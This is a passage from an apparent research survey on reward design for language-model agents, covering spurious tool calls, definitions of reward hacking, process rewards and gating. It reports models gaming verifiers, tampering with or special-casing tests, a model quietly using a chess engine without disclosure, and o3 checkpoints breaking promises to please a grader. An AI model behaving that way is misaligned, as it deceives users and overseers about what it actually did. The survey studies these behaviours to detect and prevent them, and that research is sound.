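- An evidence score tests the verdict. Let q be the probability that the agent calls the real result helpful and q′ the probability after someone alters it. If the agent said yes, the training program swaps the cited text for something irrelevant and pays q − q′. If the agent said no, the program inserts a plausible passage and pays q′ − q.
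- An answer score combines correctness with a judging model's view of whether the cited passages support the answer. Correctness gains weight as the agent improves.

On two tests that require facts from several documents, the new agent had more answers judged correct than DeepResearcher did with the same tools. It scored 67.2 percent against 61.7 on HotpotQA, and 78.0 percent against 67.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA. It also scored 4 to 9 points higher on five test sets outside its training data. The rewards may not account for the whole gain, since the new agent first learned from examples written by GPT-5. However, an agent trained only on those examples scored just 45.5 percent on HotpotQA.

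The evidence score checks only whether the agent's verdict depends on the text, so an agent could satisfy it without using the text to answer. It could recall a fact, search for it, correctly mark a matching passage as helpful, and answer from memory. The scheme discourages agents from ignoring their search results, but it also encourages them to look up what they already know. A correct answer with no search earns nothing for citations or support, so it receives at most one third of the full reward. A correct answer after a properly cited search can earn about twice as much before the evidence score is added.

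### Actions outside the known solutions

In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) report the most direct figures on successful runs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. They judged 41.6 percent of the actions in successful ALFWorld attempts to be unreasonable, and 39.6 percent in successful WebShop attempts.

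An action counts as reasonable if it matches a step in a graph of known solutions. The graph starts from annotated examples and grows as the agent finds new ways to succeed. A sensible action therefore counts as unreasonable if no recorded solution includes it. Clicking an option that is already selected may count as reasonable even though it achieves nothing.

Ding and colleagues tested whether unreasonable actions make an agent less likely to succeed. From one point in an ALFWorld task, they sampled 50 continuations with a clean history and 50 with four unreasonable actions added to the history the agent could see. The simulated house was in the same state in both cases. The success rate fell from 82 to 58 percent. The gap is probably not due to chance, but it comes from a single task and from actions that the researchers inserted.

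Their training method changes an attempt's advantage A at each step t:

- If A is positive, a reasonable action keeps A and an unreasonable one gets zero.
- If A is negative, the step gets A × Dₜ / D̄, where Dₜ counts the actions from that step onwards that made no progress, and D̄ is the average of this count over the attempt.

Ordinary GRPO does not push a useless step in either direction on average. In a group with six successes out of eight, removing the step's credit in successful runs but keeping its penalty in failed ones changes the average push to 0.25 × −0.75, or about −0.19, so the step becomes less common. The same happens to a useful step that is missing from the graph.

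Success rates rose from 70.3 to 87.0 percent in ALFWorld and from 57.0 to 64.6 percent in WebShop. In ALFWorld, withholding credit from unreasonable actions was enough by itself to raise the rate to 83.3 percent, while redistributing the penalties alone raised it to only 71.6 percent. Replacing the graph's labels with random ones lowered the rate to 47.7 percent, so the labels evidently carry information about which actions help. The gains were much smaller when the starting point was GiGPO, a method that already gives different steps different credit. Its success rate in ALFWorld rose from 90.1 to 91.9 percent.

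### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

| Study | What it counts | Standard of comparison | Attempts included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Single calls | The same call with a random crop | Successful and failed | 29 to 81% had almost no effect |
| Zeng and colleagues | Average turns with a call | The model after training with a charge for calls | Successful and failed | 60.7 to 66.7% fewer |
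| Ding and colleagues | Single actions | A graph of known solutions | Successful only | 39.6 to 41.6% outside the graph |

The results have different denominators, which is reason enough not to average them. Counting by call gives more weight to long attempts. On V*, for example, 29 percent of the Mini-o3 calls in the count by position were fourth or later calls, and these came from at most 42 of its 191 attempts. An ALFWorld action, such as opening a drawer, is often not a request for information.

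The standards of comparison can also give different results for the same step. The river agent, for example, never reads its search results. Replacing those results would show that the search had no effect, and a penalty for searching would probably teach the agent to stop. But a graph of known solutions would mark the search as reasonable if earlier successful agents had also searched first.

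## When is a spurious step reward hacking?

A spurious step in a successful attempt is reward hacking only if it raises the reward while making the result worse by the developer's own standard. Most of the spurious steps that researchers have found in reasoning and tool use waste effort but do not raise the reward, so they are not reward hacking.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions. The proxy is the one that training uses, and the true reward captures what the developer wants. Let J(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns. The two functions are hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

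J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then improves the score but worsens the result. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie in either the score or the result does not count.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, which the owner values equally. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0. The owner would rather have two clean rooms than one, so this proxy is hackable. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but a plan that scores higher than another always cleans at least as many rooms, so this proxy is unhackable.

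Almost any imperfect verifier is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more practical definition. It requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this less strict definition to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable.

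### Wasted steps, fooled verifiers and paid steps

We can apply the definition to a single step by calculating its contextual utility twice, once with the proxy reward and once with the true reward.

| Case | Effect on the proxy | Effect on the true reward | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right and a step was wasted | None | None, or a small loss if steps have a cost | No |
| A step gets a wrong solution past the verifier | Gain | None or a loss | Yes, if there is a loss |
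| The agent repeats a step that earns its own reward | Gain | None or a loss | Yes, if there is a loss |

A step that makes the right answer less likely is not a hack either, since it lowers both rewards.

Because the definition requires a loss in true reward, it oddly excludes some cheating. Suppose a coding agent is given a problem it can't solve, and writes a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. If the true reward is 1 for a working program and 0 otherwise, it is 0 with or without the trick, so the trick doesn't count as reward hacking. It does count if a false solution is worse than an admitted failure, as it usually is for the user, or if the agent starts using the trick on problems it could have solved.

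Wasteful policies can also meet the definition when the proxy leaves out a penalty that the true reward includes. Suppose the developer values a correct answer at 1 and each search at −0.05. One agent answers from memory and is right 95 percent of the time, while another makes ten searches and is right 97 percent of the time. The second agent gets the higher outcome reward, but its true reward is only 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the first. The searches are still not spurious under the outcome reward, because together they raise the success rate by two percentage points.

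Cases in which a model fools the verifier are clearer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to work out a logical rule from examples. After training on outcome rewards, they listed each example's label instead of stating a rule, and the verifier accepted the lists because it checked only whether the labels were correct. Wang (2026) introduced Countdown-Code, an environment where a model can either solve a mathematics problem or tamper with the tests that check its solution, so researchers can measure separately whether it passes the tests and whether it solves the problem. Models learned to tamper even from supervised fine-tuning when a small fraction of the training examples contained tampering.

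Some researchers define reward hacking more broadly because they want more than a correct answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) treats a complete and sound process as part of the true reward, so a model that copies a leaked answer is hacking even though its answer is right. The idea of tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without relying on its tools' results, rests on a similar standard. Under these definitions, the river agent's ignored search could count as hacking.

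The two models still differ in practice. The one that copies leaked answers will fail when there is no leak, so its behavior meets Skalse and colleagues' definition if the true reward is accuracy on questions without leaks. The river agent would do just as well if it stopped searching.

The developer's intention can be unclear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", it used the engine in one game out of ten. Hoang argues that the model may have misread the original prompt rather than knowingly violated it. A commenter replied that users need a model to do what they intend even when they haven't yet found the right wording. Both points matter for training,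 but whether winning with the engine earned any true reward depends only on the intended task.

### The case for outcome rewards

Outcome rewards can favor sound reasoning without anyone checking it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, divide attempts into those whose reasoning is accurate and complete and those whose reasoning is not. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after unsound reasoning, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages under GRPO are

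sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, sound reasoning gets positive credit on average and unsound reasoning gets negative credit.

Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.5 and half of the attempts are sound. The mean reward is 0.7 and σ is about 0.46, so the average advantage is +0.44 for sound attempts and −0.44 for unsound ones. Half of the unsound attempts still reach the right answer and get an advantage of +0.65 each, but the other half get −1.53 each.

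Now take a question where an obvious guess is right 90 percent of the time, as often as sound reasoning is. Both kinds of reasoning then have an average advantage of zero, so training favors neither. If the guess were right 95 percent of the time, training would favor the unsound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when a bias from earlier training produces right answers by chance. The loan model is an example, since sensible reasoning about income led to the wrong recommendation under a reversed rule.

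The theorem also does not cover wasted steps. A proof padded with true but irrelevant remarks still counts as sound because it is accurate and complete. The same algebra applies to any feature that correlates with success. Wen and colleagues use it to argue that reasoning grows longer during training because long chains are right more often than short ones, and that this may cause overthinking on simple problems.

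### Right answers from flawed reasoning

To test the idea, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on outcome rewards. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. With enough attempts, the original model matched or overtook the trained one on this measure.

Pass@K counts lucky guesses as correct, which matters when K is large. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 exams for every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

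When they repeated the training and examined it as it progressed, the share of correct attempts with sound reasoning rose from the start, on both easy and hard questions. But after 180 training steps, when the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial share of its responses still had flawed reasoning. The theory predicts that progress will slow at this point, since groups with only right answers provide no training signal.

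An 8-billion-parameter language model judged whether the reasoning was correct. Wen and colleagues had it judge each chain several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but errors in its judgments could still affect the results. The study shows that sound reasoning can increase under outcome rewards, but it can't show that these rewards are the best way to produce it because it has no matching run with a different reward.

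The gap between α and β may also explain why small Qwen models learned to answer many puzzles without useful reasoning, but came to reason better on hard competition problems, where unsound reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

### TRACE

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, attribute reward hacking concealed by plausible reasoning to rewards that do not constrain the intermediate steps. TRACE, a detection method from Wang, Joshi and colleagues, looks for such hacking by measuring how early the model could have earned its reward.

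Like the measure of causal importance, TRACE cuts the reasoning short at several points, but its score is the area under the curve of average reward against the percentage of the reasoning kept. Suppose the expected reward is 0.1 until the model has the answer and 0.9 afterwards. The score is 0.82 if the change comes 10 percent of the way through and 0.18 if it comes 90 percent of the way through. A score above the model's average before reinforcement learning counts as evidence of hacking.

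The researchers tested TRACE by creating loopholes and training Qwen models to exploit them. In one mathematics set-up, they disguised the correct answer as a problem number. To confirm that a model was copying this number, they replaced the number with a wrong answer and checked whether the model failed. In another set-up, the verifier accepted any negative number, and models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer.

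One comparison tested how well TRACE and a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning could tell hacked responses from honest ones. The responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on questions with leaked answers. On mathematics, TRACE had an F1 score (which here balances missed hacks against false alarms) close to 1.0, while the 72-billion-parameter model scored about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored below 0.1. TRACE cannot help when there is no reasoning to cut, and a smaller model learned to exploit a programming loophole without writing any.

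A high TRACE score shows that the model could answer early, but it doesn't prove that the model cheated. A model that has memorized a river's length can answer before writing anything, so it would score high without exploiting a loophole. In the experiments, models trained without loopholes kept low scores, but that may not hold on tasks that models learn to solve without written reasoning. The test with a wrong hint gives better evidence of a hack because it checks what the answer depends on. TRACE is useful for deciding which attempts to test this way.

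### Harmless and helpful errors

A verifier's mistakes do not all affect training equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze how differences between the proxy and the true reward change what a model learns. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of an output y changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. Rewarding a bad output by mistake therefore has little effect if the model almost never produces it. An error is also usually harmless if the mistaken reward is below the policy's initial average, unless the output is one of the best available.

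Some errors in the proxy reward even help, because rewarding a mediocre output can give it probability that would otherwise go to a better one. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 in 30 percent of attempts, the best answer worth 1 in 1 percent, and answers worth 0 in the rest. The average reward is 0.16, so the mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.102 and the best answer's at 0.0084. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer zero, its logit falls slightly, while the best answer's rises at 0.0099. Shang and colleagues prove that attraction to mediocre outputs can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also show that partial credit can hold training back when the model is much more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones.

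Lucky answers can be harmful under this analysis because they get the full reward, and they are common on guessable questions. Rare ones matter less, but the proof requires them to be exponentially rarer as training continues. The theory covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, so it cannot predict when a rare trick will spread in a real model.

### Hacking learned from honest answers

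A step that does not affect the answer during training may still affect later behavior. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them. The model did so in 28 percent of its solutions. The researchers then filtered the solutions with a language model and by hand, keeping 146 honest examples.

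They fine-tuned the model on these solutions without the prompt that encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more often than before, although every solution it had trained on was honest. When they kept the prompt in the training examples, hacking became less common.

The reasoning in the training examples is the likely explanation. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered writing a special case to get around the incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct function. Training on such passages taught the model to consider hacking even when not asked to. GPT-4o, which had not written the passages, also hacked more after training on the same data. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which began with high rates of hacking, hacked less,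 but still more than after training with the original prompt.

Training a model on the answers alone would show whether the reasoning was responsible, but Azarbal and colleagues did not run that test. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

The result is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning makes every token in the chosen examples more likely, including idle thoughts about hacking. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes the tokens in failed attempts less likely. If the verifier rejected every hack, thoughts that sometimes led to one would receive less reward than average and become less common. The examples also came from a different prompt, whereas GRPO trains a model on attempts at the prompt it was given. The version that kept the original prompt is closer to GRPO in this respect, and it reduced hacking.

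The experiment shows that reasoning can be harmful even when the answer that follows is correct. In reinforcement learning, thoughts about passing tests could still become more common if they help on other tasks or appear alongside useful steps.

### Do models come to seek reward?

Reward hacking is a behavior and reward-seeking is a motive, and either can occur without the other. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each case. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of reward to seek. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking.

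A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behavior measures how much the model follows the grader.

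They applied this to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

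On 14 programming evaluations, the models also increasingly favored the grader's preferred coding style over that of users or developers. The models' sensitivity changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the increase was fairly specific to the grader. According to OpenAI's summary, one of these other authorities was a fictional EU regulation, included as a control.

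Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack had a similar effect, raising its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests that reward hacking can make a model more sensitive to graders in general, but it provides little evidence about training that merely leaves useless steps in place.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the main finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. Outcome rewards therefore do not always produce measurable reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect more of it in models that receive more reinforcement learning and know more about their own situation, which might explain the difference, but the replication does not test either explanation. Nor does the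 o3 study compare outcome rewards with another kind of reward, so it cannot show that scoring only the outcome was responsible.

### Confining the updates

Developers can penalize hacks that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, which leaves the monitor out of the reward. When the monitor flags an attempt, the update from that attempt changes only a set of added parameters, which the developers remove after training.

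*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that removing GRAFT's removable parameters could prevent hacks, including ones the monitor had missed, while the model kept what it had learned about the intended task. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and the effect was similar when Qwen3-32B learned from other models' attempts. The reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors, so it is uncertain how well the method would work against subtler hacks in larger models. GRAFT also acts on whole attempts, so if a monitor flagged an attempt because of one useless search, the update for the useful steps in that attempt would go into the removable parameters too.

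## Does it help to reward the steps themselves?

Rewarding individual steps has raised accuracy by a few percentage points in most published comparisons, and it can make tool calls much more relevant to the question. It also gives the model something new to exploit, because the model earns reward for steps that score well, whether or not they change the answer.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers in school mathematics. Both produced similar numbers of right answers, but feedback on steps, or a learned model that imitated it, left fewer errors in the reasoning behind them. Lightman and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems and trained a model to predict them. The solutions this model picked from many candidates were right for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4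 percent for a model trained on outcomes. That experiment used the model's scores only to choose among finished solutions. Since then, researchers have largely replaced human labels with the judgments of other language models and extended the method to tool calls. They also increasingly use the scores as training rewards, which lets the policy learn to exploit errors in the scores.

### A model that scores tool calls

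A process reward model reads an unfinished attempt and predicts how good its latest step was. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, built one for tool calls in three stages:

1. DeepSeek-R1 answered questions with a search engine.
2. DeepSeek-R1 then reread each complete attempt and gave every call two marks of 0 or 1, one for whether the call was necessary and one for whether its query was good. The label is the product of the two, so a call must pass on both.
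3. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from 10,000 of these attempts to predict each label from the text up to the end of the call's result.

In a check of 100 attempts, human annotators put the accuracy of both kinds of mark at 89 percent.

During reinforcement learning, a correct answer receives a reward of 1, and each call receives a reward equal to its predicted score times a small weight. The weight was 0.01 with GRPO and 0.05 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. The training program attaches each call's reward to its last token, and each token's advantage includes the rewards that come after it. A good first search in a failed attempt is therefore penalized less than it would be if every token received the same credit.

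With GRPO, the program compares first calls with other first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. Later calls tend to score lower because errors build up. Suppose first calls average 0.8 and third calls 0.5. If the program compared all calls together, a typical third call would fall below the mean and lose reward, so the agent could gain by stopping after two. When Ma and colleagues pooled the scores, agents did stop earlier, making 2.36 searches per question instead of 2.72, and accuracy was 41.2 percent instead of 42.5.

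Adding step rewards raised average accuracy in all eight main comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. These covered writing Python code and searching, models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and both algorithms. The consistency is more convincing than any single gain. In one example, the model trained only on outcomes found a songwriter's name with its first search, searched again for information about him, and then answered with the singer's name. The model trained with step rewards stopped after the first search and correctly named the songwriter.

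However, the "necessary" mark does not measure contextual utility. In a worked example from one set of labeling instructions, a search for the capital of France gets full marks because the question asks for a fact, even though almost any language model already knows the answer. By this standard, the river agent's useless search would also get full marks. The mark still helps. When Ma and colleagues dropped it and rewarded only query quality, the agents searched too much and had the lowest accuracy of the versions compared.

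### Scoring what the tool returned

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes code to crop and edit images. They were motivated by a test of two existing agents, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, on the V* image questions. Among attempts with correct answers, only 57 percent of DeepEyes's and 43 percent of Pixel Reasoner's included a crop that showed the object the question was about.

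CodeV's reward for an attempt is

R = λ_acc × answer score + λ_tool × average score of its calls

where the weight on the answer is the larger of the two. A 32-billion-parameter judge scores each call by looking at the question and the tool's output, and decides whether the output provides useful evidence. It does not see the model's reasoning or code, because judging those had proved unreliable and expensive in early experiments. Obvious misuse, such as repeating a crop that does nothing, earns a negative score.

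Starting from the same fine-tuned model, Hou and colleagues compared several rewards:

| Reward | Average on reasoning tests | Average on perception tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.2 | 67.5 |
| Answer and calls, judged by GPT-5-nano | 52.4 | 68.7 |
| Answer and calls, judged by Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.2 | 69.7 |

The share of attempts with a relevant crop was about 1.3 to 2 times that of other tool-using models. Part of the accuracy gain may come just from the model continuing to use the tool, since the model trained on answers alone increasingly reasoned only in text.

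Although the judge scores each call separately, the formula averages the scores into one reward, and GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A useless crop in an otherwise good attempt therefore still receives positive credit, only slightly less than if the crop had been useful. A relevant crop also does not prove that the model used it. DeepEyes, which hardly uses its crops, could pass this test whenever it happened to crop the right place.

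### How models farm step rewards

The simplest step reward is a fixed bonus for each call. If an agent takes a step with probability p and the step has contextual utility U, the average push toward it under an outcome reward is p(1 − p)U. A bonus of b changes this to

p(1 − p)(U + b)

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and each search adds a bonus of 0.05, training reinforces a useless search as strongly as a search that has no bonus but raises the chance of success by five percentage points. It even reinforces a search that lowers the chance of success by three points. Five searches add 0.25, a quarter of the reward for a right answer.

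Many image agents receive a fixed bonus for any correct attempt that includes a call, which limits the total but still pays for a decorative crop. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, replaced it with the share of calls that work and help:

tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

The model judges its own crops in a separate prompt that contains only the question and the crop. It then receives the verdict, along with the crop if the crop was helpful.

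A second helpful crop adds nothing to this reward, so the model cannot inflate it by making extra calls. Even when the researchers raised the reward's weight from 0.2 to 0.8, the model still made about one call per question. However, accuracy fell at the higher weights, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model favoring calls that the judge rates highly over correct answers.

When the researchers scaled the reward by the share of helpful calls, 53.1 percent of the correct attempts that used crops on HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large images, had at least one helpful crop. Without that scaling, the figure fell to 9.8 percent. Average accuracy on the perception tests fell much less, from 79.4 to 78.1 percent. The reward evidently changed where the model cropped, but most of its right answers did not depend on cropping the right place.

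The formula applies only to attempts with at least one tool call. If an attempt without calls gets no tool reward, a right answer earns 1 when the agent relies on memory or a first look at the image, and 1.2 when it makes a helpful crop first. The agent then has a reason to crop even when it can already see the answer.

### Sums and minimums

When an attempt has many steps, the training program has to combine their scores. The choice determines whether padding pays. Take an attempt with one good step scored 0.9 and one bad step scored 0.2, then add two easy steps that each score 0.9 but contribute nothing:

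| Way of combining the scores | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.10 | 2.90 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Reinforcement learning normally adds up future rewards, so it rewards this padding. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) identify the sum as the main reason models exploit process reward models. They instead set the value of a step to the lowest score from that step onwards. In the example without padding, both steps get 0.2 if the bad step comes last, but if it comes first, the good step keeps its 0.9.

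In experiments on mathematics, training with the sum of the step rewards collapsed almost at once. Training with their minimum matched the accuracy of training with outcome rewards in about 30 percent as many training steps. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems reduced hacking further and produced the best model.

An extra step can lower the minimum step score but never raise it, so a model can protect its score by writing fewer steps. This discourages padding but could also discourage a risky search that often fails but occasionally leads to the solution. The reward for causally important reasoning had a similar weakness, since a model could raise its score by leaving out useful information.

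### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to add rewards for steps without changing which policy is best. They mention an earlier experiment in which a simulated cyclist received rewards for moving toward a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles. Under their method, an agent that loses progress also loses the reward it received for that progress.

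The designer gives each history h a number Φ(h), called its potential, which can express how promising the situation looks. A step that leads from h to h′ then earns an additional reward of

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. It equals 1 if later rewards count in full. The potential of every finished attempt must be zero.

To see why this is safe, let an attempt pass through the histories h₀, h₁, …, h_T. With γ = 1, the additional rewards add up to

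[Φ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)] + [Φ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)] + … + [Φ(h_T) − Φ(h_{T−1})] = Φ(h_T) − Φ(h₀) = −Φ(h₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. With a discount, the potentials cancel in the same way once the reward at step t is weighted by γᵗ. Only Φ(h₀) remains, and it depends on the prompt alone, so every attempt at a question gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other reward based on the step and the situations before and after it can guarantee that the best policy stays the best in every environment.

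Suppose the potential is 0.3 before the agent finds a passage giving the river's length and 0.9 afterwards. Finding the passage earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A right answer then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, so the totals are 0.7 and −0.3. If the agent skips the search, a right answer earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a wrong one −0.3. The total reward for a given answer is therefore the same with or without the search, though the agent receives some of it earlier if it finds the passage.

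A fixed bonus per call fails this test. To produce a bonus of 0.05 for each call, the potential would have to be 0.05 times the number of calls so far. After five calls it would be 0.25, and that amount would have to be subtracted at the final answer. An ordinary bonus is never subtracted, so the attempt with five calls stays 0.25 ahead. The rewards in *CodeV* and *FaithEyes*, and those from the Tool-call Reward Model, don't cancel either, so all three can change which policy is best.

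The guarantee also limits what potential-based rewards can do. If a training program sums them into one score per attempt, subtracting GRPO's group mean cancels them out. If it credits each token with all the rewards that follow, the token's return is the final reward minus the potential at that point. The potential then acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise but adds no incentive to avoid a harmless but useless search.

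### Should a wrong answer earn step rewards?

Gating means paying a step reward only when the final answer is correct. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s the step score, and b its weight. The two options are

gated: c + c × b × s

ungated: c + b × s

Suppose an agent is right with probability p₀ if it answers directly and p₁ if it first makes a call that scores 1. The gated reward adds a bonus b for the call only if the answer is correct, so it favors the call when p₁(1 + b) > p₀. The ungated reward adds b whether or not the answer is correct, so it favors the call when p₁ + b > p₀. With b = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.6, the gated agent will accept a call that lowers its chance of success to just above 50 percent, and the ungated agent will accept one that lowers it to just above 40 percent. On a hard question with p₀ = 0.1, the ungated agent prefers the call even if it makes success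 impossible. The gate prevents this, but if every attempt at a question fails, the gated rewards are all zero and give no information about which steps were better.

Three experiments compared the options and reached different conclusions:

| Method | What earns the step reward | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongTraceRL | Naming the entities that link the question to its answer | Average score of 59.0 | Average score of 57.1 |
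| OpenReward | Choosing the right search tool | No excessive searching | Excessive searching |
| FaithEyes | The share of calls that work and help | Tool use fell to almost zero | About one call per question |

In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from about 128,000 tokens of documents. Each question requires following a chain of eight links between Wikipedia entities, such as people and places. A right answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for naming the entities in the chain. A wrong answer earns nothing, even if it names those entities. Without this rule, a model could collect part of the reward by listing names from the documents.

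Their results show that the gate helped, but not that it was necessary. Training the same 4-billion-parameter model on outcomes alone gave an average of 53.7, and the ungated version scored 3.4 points higher. It also beat the gated version on one of the five tests. Lin and colleagues argue that the ungated model learned to list entities, but its entity score was lower than the gated model's throughout training. If the model had been exploiting the entity reward, that score should have been higher. A simpler explanation is that rewarding wrong attempts weakened the incentive to find the answer.

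In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide which of two long responses is better, using searches of Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. Rewarding only the final decision led the model to avoid searching, and its accuracy fell. Rewarding the right choice of tool without a gate led it to search excessively. They describe the ungated version's behavior and training curve but give no accuracy figure, so it is unclear how the extra searches affected accuracy.

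In the gated version of *FaithEyes*, the share of tool calls that failed to run peaked at about 18 percent. The number of calls then fell toward zero and never recovered. Wang and colleagues explain that on questions the model cannot answer, the gate removes any reward for writing code that works, so the code can deteriorate. Broken code probably also makes attempts with calls less successful than direct answers, so training would push the model to stop making calls. The comparison shows that the gate ended tool use, but it does not track accuracy, so it does not show how many correct answers were lost as a result.

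Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. The FaithEyes model has to write working Python, a skill it can lose, and it can always fall back on the original image. LongTraceRL involves no tool calls because all the documents are in the prompt, and naming an entity can't cause an execution error as code can. OpenReward's model chooses between two responses, so a guess is right half the time and few groups will contain only failures.

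The scores also differ in how easily a model can earn them without solving the task. Listing names or making another search requires little skill, so rewarding it after a wrong answer is risky. FaithEyes rewards the share of calls that produce a helpful crop, which takes some skill, and the model cannot raise that share just by making more calls. This suggests requiring a correct answer before giving the step score when that score is easy to earn, and dropping the requirement when the step is difficult and right answers are rare. None of the three teams tested the same score on both kinds of task, so this remains a hypothesis.

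### Charging for calls

Instead of paying for good calls, a developer can charge for all of them. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, proposed a method called OTC-PO, which multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of calls grows. Let m be the number of calls in the attempt and n the smallest number with which the model has answered that question correctly so far. In the GRPO version, the factor is

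cos(πm / (2m + c)) if n = 0

sin(πm / (m + n)) if n > 0

where c is a constant that the researchers set to the maximum number of calls, which was four for searching. If the model has answered a question without searching, a right answer is worth 1 with no search, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. If it has needed at least two searches, a right answer is worth 1 with two and 0.87 with four. The PPO version always uses the first formula.

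This method is also gated, since a wrong answer gets no reward however few calls the model makes. The gate matters because any model can avoid making calls. When Wang and colleagues added the factor to the reward instead of multiplying by it, the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

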